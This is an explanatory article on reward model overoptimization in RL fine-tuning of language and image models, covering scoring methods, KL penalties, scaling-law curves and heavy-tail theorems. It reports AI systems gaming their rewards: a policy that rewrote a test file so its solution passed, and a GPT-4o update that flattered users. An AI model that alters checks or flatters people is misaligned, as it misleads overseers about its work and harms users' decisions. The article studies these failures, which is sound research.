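# Proxy drift in RL fine-tuning: when a learned score keeps rising and real quality does not

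## Training a model to raise a learned score

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. A model that already writes fluent text produces answers to prompts, a scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the scorer can be a short program that checks the final result. Nobody knows how to write such a program for a clear medical explanation or a good short story, so developers use a second, learned model as the scorer. Its output is called a proxy score because it stands in for the quality the developers want.

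The learned score is an imperfect proxy for quality, and RL optimizes it strongly. Past some point, the score can keep rising while quality stalls or gets worse. The literature mostly calls this reward model overoptimization. Proxy drift is a shorter name that also covers other kinds of scorers.

### One round of training

RL researchers call the model being trained the policy, a rule that gives every possible output a probability. Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn. The policy generates four answers, which differ because sampling involves chance, and the scorer gives them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. An update then changes the policy's weights to make answers like the last two more likely and answers like the first two less likely. The next round uses the updated policy and new prompts.

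How hard to push on each answer is a matter of the update rule. The workhorse of recent years is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each answer only with the others written for the same prompt:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The four scores above have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives that answer's advantage, and the update raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly. A clipping rule limits how much one batch of samples can change any token's probability.

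Dividing by the standard deviation discards the overall size of the differences between scores. Scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 give the same four advantages as scores spaced 0.2 apart, so a gap of 0.01, which may be only noise in the scorer, pushes the policy as hard as a gap of 0.2. The only exception is when every answer in a group gets the same score, in which case, as *RePO* (2025) points out, all the advantages are zero.

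The update also reinforces every property of a high-scoring answer, whether or not that property raised the score. If the answer that scored 0.8 was accurate, long and full of bullet points, the update favors all three. Over many groups, the properties that do raise the score are reinforced most. If the scorer gives longer answers higher scores, the policy learns to write longer answers. Length is then a shortcut, meaning a feature that raises the proxy score without raising quality.

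### Where the score comes from

A reward model learns from comparisons. Annotators see two answers to one prompt and pick the better, and the model learns to predict their picks. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that each answer has a hidden score r and that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the predicted chance that an annotator chooses A is 73%; with a three-point lead, it is 95%. In *Lecture 2* of an online course on post-training, Lambert derives the training loss from this probability. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the chosen answer scored one point higher, the loss is 0.31; if it scored one point lower, 1.31. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 5 has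 no meaning by itself.

A discriminator is a classifier trained to distinguish reference outputs, written by people or by a stronger model, from the policy's own outputs. It needs no annotators because the developers already know where each text came from. It learns to give a high probability D to the references by minimizing binary cross-entropy, where the loss is −log D for each reference output and −log(1 − D) for each policy output. If a discriminator gives 0.8 to a human-written reference story and 0.3 to a story from the policy, its total loss is 0.22 + 0.36 = 0.58. If it gives 0.5 to both, its total loss is 1.39. Because the labels record origin and not quality, even a perfect discriminator measures only how typical an output is of the references compared with the policy.

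Researchers turn the discriminator's score, D, into a reward in different ways. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) uses log D. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses D, but sets the reward to zero if the output fails a separate check. The robot-control method in *TAD* (2026) uses log D − log(1 − D), which is positive whenever D exceeds one half. For an output that passes the check and has D = 0.8, the three rewards are −0.22, 0.8 and 1.39. Developers can fit the discriminator once and freeze it, or keep refitting it on the policy's latest outputs.

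The third option, a judge, is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade answers, usually with no training for the job. It can grade an answer as a whole, as in the story-writing experiments of Damani and colleagues, where the judge reads the policy's story beside a human one and picks the better. Or it can use a rubric, a weighted list of criteria written for one prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer. The judge marks each criterion met or not met, and a formula adds up the marks. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a criterion with negative weight describes a fault, and an answer earns the points by avoiding it. With weights of 5, 3 and −2, an answer that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault scores (5 + 2) / 10 =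 0.7.

### How far the policy has moved

After thousands of updates the policy may behave very differently from the model it started as. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over all outputs y of π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the trained policy's probability for output y, and π₀(y) is the starting policy's. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the starting policy gives two answers equal probability and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or 0.37 nats. For real text, the sum has too many terms to compute, so trainers estimate it from samples.

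Many training recipes charge the policy for this distance. They maximize

average proxy score − β × KL

where β sets the price. With β = 0.1, a change in behavior that costs 5 nats has to add more than half a point to the average score to pay for itself. The reasoning is that a learned scorer is most reliable on outputs like those it learned from, which tend to resemble what the starting policy writes. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), though, many GRPO implementations set it to zero and drop the term, so plenty of runs have no such brake at all.

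Best-of-n sampling raises the proxy score without any training, by generating n outputs from the model and keeping the one with the highest score. This also shifts the distribution of outputs, by log n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and only about 10 for n = 60,000. Researchers like best-of-n because the shift depends only on n, so the details of a training run can't affect the result.

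### AUC and win rate

AUC (area under the curve), a common statistic in this literature, is the chance that a classifier scores a random reference output above a random policy output. For example, if two references score 0.9 and 0.4 and two policy outputs score 0.6 and 0.2, the reference scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means that the policy's outputs tend to score as more reference-like than the references do, which is a concern if the classifier is used as a reward.

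Win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that one system wins, and it depends on how ties are counted. Wiliński and colleagues have a judge compare each pair in both orders and call it a tie when the two verdicts disagree. One of their tests, on answers written for children, had 198 wins, 118 losses and 84 ties. The win rate was 62.7% with ties left out, and would be 60% with each tie counted as half a win.

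The same test is a reason to be cautious about judging a reward by its AUC. The discriminator separated reference answers written by GPT-5.1 from the policy's answers with an AUC of 0.910 on held-out prompts. But using it to select the best of 16 policy answers gave a win rate of only 62.7% against a random choice from the same 16. For answers aimed at adults, the AUC was 0.833 and the win rate was 54.1%, with a confidence interval that included 50%. Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the 16 candidates were too similar for selection to help much. The two tasks also differ, since a discriminator that can tell GPT-5.1's answers from the policy's can't necessarily rank the policy's own answers.

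### What counts as drift

To check whether a rising proxy score reflects real quality, researchers compare it with a gold score, which the model was not trained to raise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gave overoptimization its current meaning and was the first to study it systematically. It used a large reward model to provide the gold score and trained smaller ones on the large model's preferences to serve as proxies. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains against a cheap judge and checks periodically with a stronger one that costs about twenty times as much. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three frontier models and count a criterion as met only if all three agree.

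None of these is a perfect measure of quality. Yang and colleagues call their gold score the best available estimate of quality, which seems right. If the proxy and the gold scorer share a flaw, such as a preference for long answers, a policy can exploit it and raise both scores without improving real quality.

Proxy drift is a stretch of training in which the proxy score rises while independent measures of quality stay flat or worsen. Usage varies on whether flat measures count. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) first says that performance "can plateau or degrade", but later defines overoptimization as the regime where true reward strictly falls. The broader definition is more practical because a run that uses compute without improving quality has already failed.

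Drift begins when true quality stops growing, so a growing gap between the two scores is not enough to show it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Under this model, training can add 0.1 of quality and 0.2 of bias, in which case the proxy score overstates a real improvement.

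Proxy drift differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and scores lower on new ones. In drift, the policy learns to raise the proxy score in a way that generalizes to new examples. When Mahmoud and colleagues scored their policies on held-out prompts, the reward from the weak training judge still rose sharply, while the panel's reward leveled off. Yang and colleagues found the same split on benchmarks outside the training data, where the proxy score kept rising after the gold score had peaked and begun to fall. Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of the same course, accordingly treats drift as a problem of measurement and overfitting as one of generalization.

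Drift is easier to distinguish from ordinary overfitting in the policy than in the reward model. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the companion textbook, lists a reward model that overfitted its comparison data as one possible cause of drift. The reward model can therefore overfit in the ordinary sense, and the policy trained against it can then drift.

Saturation is more benign: the policy has learned what it can from the scorer, and both scores level off. But it can occur together with drift. During the last 200 steps of one medical run by Yang and colleagues, the reward on training prompts averaged 98% of the maximum, so the run looked finished. On the outside benchmark, however, the cheap judge's score was still rising while the gold score was falling. A flat gold curve may also mean that the gold measure is too coarse, or too near its ceiling, to register further improvement.

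Reward hacking is a broader term than proxy drift. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any exploitation of an imperfect reward, including rewards that are ordinary code. In an example from Damani and colleagues, a policy had to solve an arithmetic puzzle and return its solution with an unchanged test file, and the reward came from running the solution against the test. The policy learned to rewrite the test. It exploited a bug in a hand-written reward, and no learned score was involved. Yang and colleagues also use the term "reward hacking", as do Mahmoud and colleagues, but both papers measure drift.

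### Quality and detectability

The quality of a policy's outputs is different from their detectability, which is how well a test not used in training can distinguish them from reference outputs. An output can be excellent but obviously machine-made, or mediocre but able to pass for human. *TAD* states that its discriminator's reward measures likeness to the teacher, not whether the robot completed its task.

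When Damani and colleagues trained a model to write stories using a judge's preference alone, its stories had the highest win rate against human stories, even when a different and stronger judge did the final evaluation. Their mix of tone, pacing, genre and other features was also the farthest from the human mix. Training on the discriminator alone kept the stories close to the human mix but barely improved the win rate. More than half of the judge-trained stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. Given an even mixture of the two, a reader who labeled every ominous story "machine" and every other story "human" would therefore be right at least 70% of the time, without considering whether any of the stories was good.

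## The rise, peak and fall of true quality

To find where drift begins, researchers have to measure true quality repeatedly during a run. This is expensive with human judges, because quality differs only slightly between neighboring points and each point takes many comparisons to measure precisely. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead of human judges. The curves they published in 2022 are still the usual baseline for work on drift, although the models they used are now very old.

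### A reward model in place of people

The setup came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow written instructions. The policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model already trained on human demonstrations. A 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project supplied the gold score.

The policy generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model scored both. The higher-scoring answer always counted as preferred, however close the scores were. This produced 100,000 artificial comparisons. Gao and colleagues held out 10% for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized the policy against each proxy, with RL or best-of-n, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. To make scores comparable, they set the starting policy's average score to zero and scaled the gold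 score to a variance of one.

One prompt was the riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 candidate answers, a fairly small proxy (12 million parameters) scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave that answer 0.48. Out of 100 candidates, the proxy's top choice was a sentence about a tornado, which it badly overrated, scoring it 0.90 when the gold score was −0.34. The curve for a single prompt is jagged, and the gold score for this one recovered with still more candidates. The smooth pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

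### Two formulas and their peaks

On average, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit the gold curves well. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, because KL behaves like a squared distance.

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

RL: R = d(a − b·log d)

R is the policy's average gold score minus the starting policy's. The constant a reflects how much quality the policy gains per unit of distance early on, and b reflects how quickly that gain shrinks. Both depend on the proxy, including its size and how much data it was trained on.

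The peak is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). If a = 1 and b = 0.2 (round numbers for illustration, not fitted values), the peak is at d = 2.5, where the KL is 2.5² = 6.25 nats and the gold score is 1.25. Best-of-n reaches that distance when n is about 1,400.

For RL, the slope of the gold score is a − b·log d − b, so the score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b·d. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, the KL is 7.4 nats and the gold score is 1.36. The table extends both examples past their peaks.

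| KL (nats) | n for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.20 | 1.31 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.80 | 1.23 |
| 25 | 200 billion | 0.00 | 0.98 |

Both curves are fairly flat near their peaks, so stopping a little early or late loses little quality. The best-of-n curve returns to the starting quality at four times the KL of its peak, whatever the constants. The RL curve does so at about 7.4 times, which in this example is 55 nats. Best-of-n users are unlikely to lose the whole gain this way, because they would have to draw 200 billion answers, which nobody does in practice. An RL run has no such limit, because the policy can keep moving away from the starting model for as long as training continues.

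Gao and colleagues chose their formulas by trying different shapes, so a good fit to the same data proves little. The best-of-n formula has stronger support. They settled on it when their data stopped at n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then ran the experiment out to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the new points were close to the prediction. They did not run an equivalent test of the RL formula, although fits to the early part of the runs did extrapolate to later parts. The RL formula also can't be right very near the start, where its slope is infinite.

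The researchers never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy score. The proxy score seemed to grow roughly linearly with d, even after the gold score had started to fall. A developer who watched only the proxy score would therefore get little warning of the gold score's peak.

### What moves the peak

True quality peaked higher with larger proxies. In the RL runs, the same value of a worked for every proxy size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The exponential in the RL formula makes the peak very sensitive to b. In the example above, cutting b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. For best-of-n, both constants changed with proxy size, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count.

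More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them achieved little. Larger models didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass this threshold, though Gao and colleagues warn that other internal results at OpenAI contradicted that finding. Adding new data helped more than repeating the same data. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons reduced the loss to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

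Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean law for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one and support it with a larger version of the experiment. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then selected from up to 8,192 answers per prompt.

Their theory treats the quality of possible answers as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It gives an upper limit on the gain in true quality:

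gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The K part of the limit arises because a budget of K nats lets the policy choose roughly the best of e^K draws, and the best of N draws from a bell curve lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average. The M part arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and carry no information about any others, so at best the policy can pick the top relevant answer among those 2M. The limit is the smaller of the two parts.

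If this is right, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million adds only 6.9 nats to the KL budget that the data can support. The measured peaks followed the square root of log M closely, with an R² (the share of variation that a fit accounts for) of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. Plain log M fit that proxy almost as well, at 0.990, so the experiment can't clearly separate the two there. The larger proxies favored the square root somewhat more clearly. When the researchers added enough noise to flip a third of the labels, the R² values fell to between 0.95 and 0.96. The formula describes the height of the peak but not the decline after it.

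Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy was no quicker to exploit the proxy. They compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. This is reassuring, but it rests on two models, both weak by today's standards, and Gao and colleagues caution that systems capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model could break the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which uses language-model judges as scorers, links both larger policies and larger judges to higher peak gold ratings across 16 configurations. It does not call this a general law, because the grid is sparse and the same learned evaluator that supplied the ratings also picked the checkpoints.

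### Distance, penalties and fresh reward models

RL moves much further from the starting policy in KL than best-of-n does for the same improvement. Best-of-n only picks among answers the starting policy already generates. Each RL update builds on the previous one, and without a KL penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that movement is unrelated to the reward. The same KL therefore represents different amounts of optimization in the two methods, so the peaks at 6.25 and 7.4 nats in the worked examples shouldn't be compared. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, though RL needed a larger rise in proxy score at first and reached a higher gold peak.

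Many training recipes include a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. A larger penalty made the run settle closer to the starting policy, but the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without the penalty. Like early stopping, the penalty could keep the policy from going past the peak but couldn't raise the peak. It did raise the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues suspect that this result depends on their training settings, so it is weak grounds for dropping the penalty elsewhere.

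They also used the RL formula to estimate what would happen if developers trained a new reward model on fresh comparisons several times during a run. Suppose there are k rounds, each covers a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same throughout. One round adds (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)) to the gold score, and all k rounds together add

d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The benefit of k rounds over a single round is b·d·log k. By this formula, four rounds would add 1.9 to the peak of 1.36 in the earlier RL example. Gao and colleagues didn't run the repeated version, and they expect the formula to fail once the rounds become too short.

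### The gold score is also a model

In the riddle example, the best of 30,000 answers was a sentence about a pothole. The gold model gave it 0.55, slightly more than the 0.48 it gave to "A sponge", which most people would say is the answer.

The gold curves therefore show how far a proxy departs from another reward model, and people's judgments may differ from both. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Their setup captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels it learned from, but not the mismatch between those labels and what people want. The proxies also shared an architecture with the gold model and learned directly from its labels, so any flaws the two had in common would hide part of the decline that human judges would have seen.

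True quality doesn't always rise and then fall. If a proxy equals true quality plus a constant, its scores are all wrong but its ranking is perfect, so selecting by it does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this example to argue that an imperfect proxy can produce several kinds of curve. Drawing on a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, it lists steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. The result depends on whether the proxy's errors favor the outputs that optimization makes more common.

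### Summaries judged by people

A human version of the curve came before the artificial one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. Paid labelers supplied the comparisons for the reward model.

To find out how far they could push RL against such a model, the researchers trained several policies against one reward model, each with a different KL penalty. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with ones written by the original posters. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' preference for them fell further and further below what the reward model predicted. With the most optimization, higher predicted preference went with lower actual preference. This is the best direct evidence that people see the same rise and fall, though it comes from one task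 and an early version of the reward model that the team later replaced.

A reward model that becomes misleading under heavy optimization can still be very useful for improving real quality under moderate optimization. Labelers preferred summaries from the project's final 6.7-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length.

Other tests revealed weaknesses in the reward models that a policy could exploit. In one, people edited summaries to improve them. When an edit shortened a summary, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A smaller reward model usually scored a human-written summary higher after the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end, even though the posts came from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody was asking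 for advice.

Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-n, with up to 2,048 candidates. They compared their reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference. Quality peaked sooner and much lower with ROUGE than with the reward models. At the same average reward, labelers found best-of-n and RL summaries about equally good, although the RL policy had moved further from the starting model in KL. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' later finding that proxy score is a better scale than KL distance for comparing the two methods.

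Optimization can also make comparisons harder to judge. The larger reward model agreed with labelers on 69.7% of pairs when both summaries came from the 6.7-billion-parameter model before RL, and on 62.3% when both came from the RL-trained model of the same size. Much of this drop probably reflects pairs that were closer in quality, rather than the reward model failing on new kinds of text, because the labelers' agreement with one another also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%.

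### Two cases from production

Companies seldom publish curves from the training of released models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, is a partial exception. For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek relied on rule-based checks and avoided learned reward models, which in its experience were easy to exploit in large-scale RL. For general requests, it needed a learned score, so it built a helpfulness reward model.

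DeepSeek trained this reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers randomized, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear average difference. It also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model wouldn't simply reward length. These precautions didn't prevent drift. A graph in the report shows the helpfulness reward rising during training while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls. In response, DeepSeek used the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the final RL stage's 1,700 steps. The released model still outperformed 96.3% of human competitors on Codeforces.

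The graph is evidence from a large-scale project, but it doesn't quite show that answers became less helpful. Codeforces measures programming, while the reward model measured the helpfulness of answers to general, non-reasoning questions. A policy could become truly more helpful on those questions and lose programming skill as a side effect. DeepSeek interprets the result as reward hacking, which may well be correct. To settle the question, we would need human ratings of the general answers from the same run, which the report doesn't give.

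A more public failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished rolling it out on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company gave its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings can favor agreeable answers, so the new signal probably increased sycophancy further. OpenAI calls this an early assessment. It published no scores from the training run, so outsiders can't tell whether a proxy kept rising after quality had peaked. Changing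 the mix of rewards is also a different problem from over-optimizing a fixed reward.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. None of the pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said, correctly as it turned out, that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users. Those signals, like the new reward, measured whether users liked an answer in the moment. If flattery raises both, this kind of trial can't expose it.

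### Image generators

Drift also occurs in image generators. In *MEND*, Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) introduce a training method that changes an image only if the gain in reward is large enough to justify the size of the change. As a stress test, they trained the same starting model, SD3.5-M, for 200 updates against each of two learned scorers.

One was the LAION aesthetic predictor, which rates how attractive an image looks without reference to the prompt. The other was PickScore, trained on people's choices between images made for the same prompt. The researchers then applied several scorers to images for 136 test prompts. Like PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3 predict human preferences, while CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. Diversity is the average difference between images made for the same prompt.

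| Measure | Starting model | After aesthetic training | After PickScore training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 5.16 | 9.66 | 6.22 |
| PickScore | 20.62 | 18.43 | 23.78 |
| ImageReward | −0.49 | −1.56 | 1.04 |
| CLIPScore | 0.239 | 0.099 | 0.270 |
| HPSv3 | −6.58 | −6.71 | 3.34 |
| Diversity | 0.568 | 0.192 | 0.238 |

Training on the aesthetic score raised that score from 5.2 to 9.7, while PickScore, ImageReward and CLIPScore collapsed. Saini and colleagues write that every other evaluator collapsed, but HPSv3 rose to −5.90 by update 50 and then fell to just below its starting value, a small version of the rise and fall described in this section. Much of the damage came early. CLIPScore was already down to 0.155 by update 50, so stopping there would have avoided only part of it.

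PickScore training had a much better outcome. By update 50, every other score had improved substantially. Over the next 150 updates, PickScore gained another 0.63, while the other scores rose slightly or fluctuated but kept their earlier gains. HPSv3, for example, climbed more than nine points in the first 50 updates, then went from 2.93 to 3.34 over the next 150.

Both runs used the same training method and the same number of updates, so the difference must come from the scorers. The most likely explanation is that PickScore takes the prompt into account and the aesthetic predictor does not. A policy that ignores the prompt therefore loses reward under PickScore, while the aesthetic predictor can still reward it for making more attractive pictures. The aesthetic run also moved further from the starting model's images by update 50 than the PickScore run did in all 200 updates, so the number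 of updates is a poor measure of how strongly a run has optimized its score.

The good results for PickScore warrant some caution. No people rated the images, and three of the scorers in the table were trained on human preferences between images, so they may share biases that a policy can exploit. Saini and colleagues note that many of their images are more saturated than the originals and attribute this to a bias in the reward. Diversity also fell by more than half under PickScore training, and none of the quality scores reflects that loss.

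The method's check on each change did not protect the aesthetic run, because it weighs the size of the change against the training reward alone. A scorer based on human preferences can fail in the same way if training continues long enough. Saini and colleagues extended another run, trained on HPSv2.1, from 100 updates to 200. The HPSv2.1 score kept rising, while the score from HPSv3, a later scorer in the same series, fell.

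## How selection turns scoring errors into losses

Selecting outputs by score favors those the scorer happens to overrate. If the scorer's errors are ordinary random noise, selection makes the improvement look larger than it is but never makes quality worse on average. The drop in gold scores that Gao and colleagues found therefore needs another explanation.

### Random noise

Suppose the proxy score is the sum of quality and noise, which are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the output selected by best-of-16 has an expected proxy score of about 2.5. Because quality and noise vary equally, each contributes half of that on average, which makes the expected quality 1.25.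 With best-of-1,000, the expected proxy score is 4.6 and the expected quality is 2.3.

More noise makes selection less efficient. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, best-of-16 gives a proxy score of 3.9 and a quality of only 0.8. In general, an output with proxy score u has an expected quality of

u × var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(noise))

The fraction is always positive, so harder selection keeps raising expected quality, no matter how noisy the scorer is. This kind of noise does even less harm in RL than in best-of-n. It slows learning, but it varies from answer to answer without a pattern, so the policy can't learn to exploit it.

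For quality to fall, the errors must have a pattern. A rule from evolutionary biology, the Robertson–Price identity, shows which pattern matters. If each small step of selection makes an output more common in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average, then

change in average quality ∝ covariance of quality and proxy score

where the covariance is over the outputs the policy currently produces. Average quality rises as long as better outputs tend to score higher, and falls once better outputs tend to score lower. In the noise example, the covariance stays at 1 no matter how far selection goes. Proxy drift begins when the covariance reaches zero. That can happen even if the scorer never changes, because the policy's outputs do.

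The noise example is one form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four forms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They call the noise effect regressional. The extremal effect occurs when selection reaches outputs so unusual that the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. The causal effect occurs when the score depends on something that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. For example, careful answers often cite sources, but adding citations to a careless answer doesn't make it careful. The adversarial effect requires another agent that exploits the measure for its own purposes. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in their gold scores mainly to the extremal effect.

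### Rare but enormous errors

Even errors unrelated to quality can wipe out the gain from selection if some of them are large enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. Their results depend on the tail of the score distribution, meaning how quickly the chance of a score above x shrinks as x grows. If F̄(x) is that chance, the distribution is heavy-tailed when

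e^(tx) × F̄(x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

In other words, the tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Incomes are a familiar example. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues write U for the proxy score, V for true quality and X for the error, so that U = V + X. Suppose U is heavy-tailed under the starting policy π₀. Then for any target M, however large, and any distance ε, however small, there is a policy π with

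average U > M and KL(π‖π₀) < ε

A policy can raise its average score substantially while staying close to the starting policy. Suppose that a share 1/x³ of the starting policy's outputs score above x, for any x of at least 1, so that one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A new policy that makes such outputs 1% of the total, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by about 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the starting policy. A policy that instead produces scores above a million, once in 100,000 outputs, gains the same 15 points with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The second policy needs less divergence because the score of each extreme output grows faster than the divergence needed to produce it.

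Nearly all of this policy's outputs still come from the starting model's distribution, so its average quality hardly changes. If true quality V is light-tailed, then as the KL approaches zero, average V approaches a value no higher than where it started, while average U can grow without limit. This is the "catastrophic Goodhart" of the paper's title. The theorem applies to language models as well as abstract distributions, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text and the reward depends only on the finished text.

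With light tails, the trick stops working. If the share of outputs above x is e^(−x), gaining 10 points by the same method costs about 10 nats, whether the target is a score of 1,000 or a million. More generally, any limit on the KL then also limits the average proxy score. And if X and V are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, loosening the penalty keeps improving the policy:

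average V under the optimal policy → ∞ as β → 0

where β is the penalty weight. The normal-noise example is a special case.

The same contrast appears without KL. Kwa and colleagues also consider a system that accepts any output whose proxy score is above a threshold t. With independent light-tailed error (strictly, error whose tail shrinks faster than any exponential), average quality grows without limit as t rises, provided V has no maximum. With independent heavy-tailed error, and a sufficiently lighter tail for V, average quality returns to that of the unselected outputs. This happens because, at very high thresholds, almost every accepted output got through on a huge error, and the error is independent of quality.

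So heavy-tailed noise can make quality rise and then fall. But under this kind of selection it can't push quality below its starting level, because a better output is still somewhat more likely to pass the threshold than a worse one. The image generator that Saini and colleagues trained on an aesthetic score matched its prompts far worse at the end of training than at the beginning, so independent errors of any size are a poor explanation for that loss.

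The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary penalized run is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL, which leaves room for quality to improve. They are more worried about recipes that cap the KL or keep adjusting the penalty to hold the KL near a target.

### Measuring the tails

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models are heavy-tailed, using a small OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They couldn't measure the errors directly without knowing true quality, so they measured the rewards, reasoning that light-tailed rewards usually mean light-tailed errors.

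Kwa and colleagues used two reward models, Starling and a Pythia model, to score 30,000 strings of random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores for random strings were roughly normally distributed, as were Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to interpret, because one plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, while a standard estimator of tail weight was consistent with a light one. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama texts because RL fine-tuning doesn't start from a policy that writes random tokens.

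Sampling seldom turns up extreme outputs, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with high Starling rewards. The best one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the Llama model, but it was extremely improbable, with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would raise its average reward by about 0.02 and diverge from the starting model by 13 nats. Best-of-n sampling reaches the same divergence with about 1.7 million samples and raises the reward much more.

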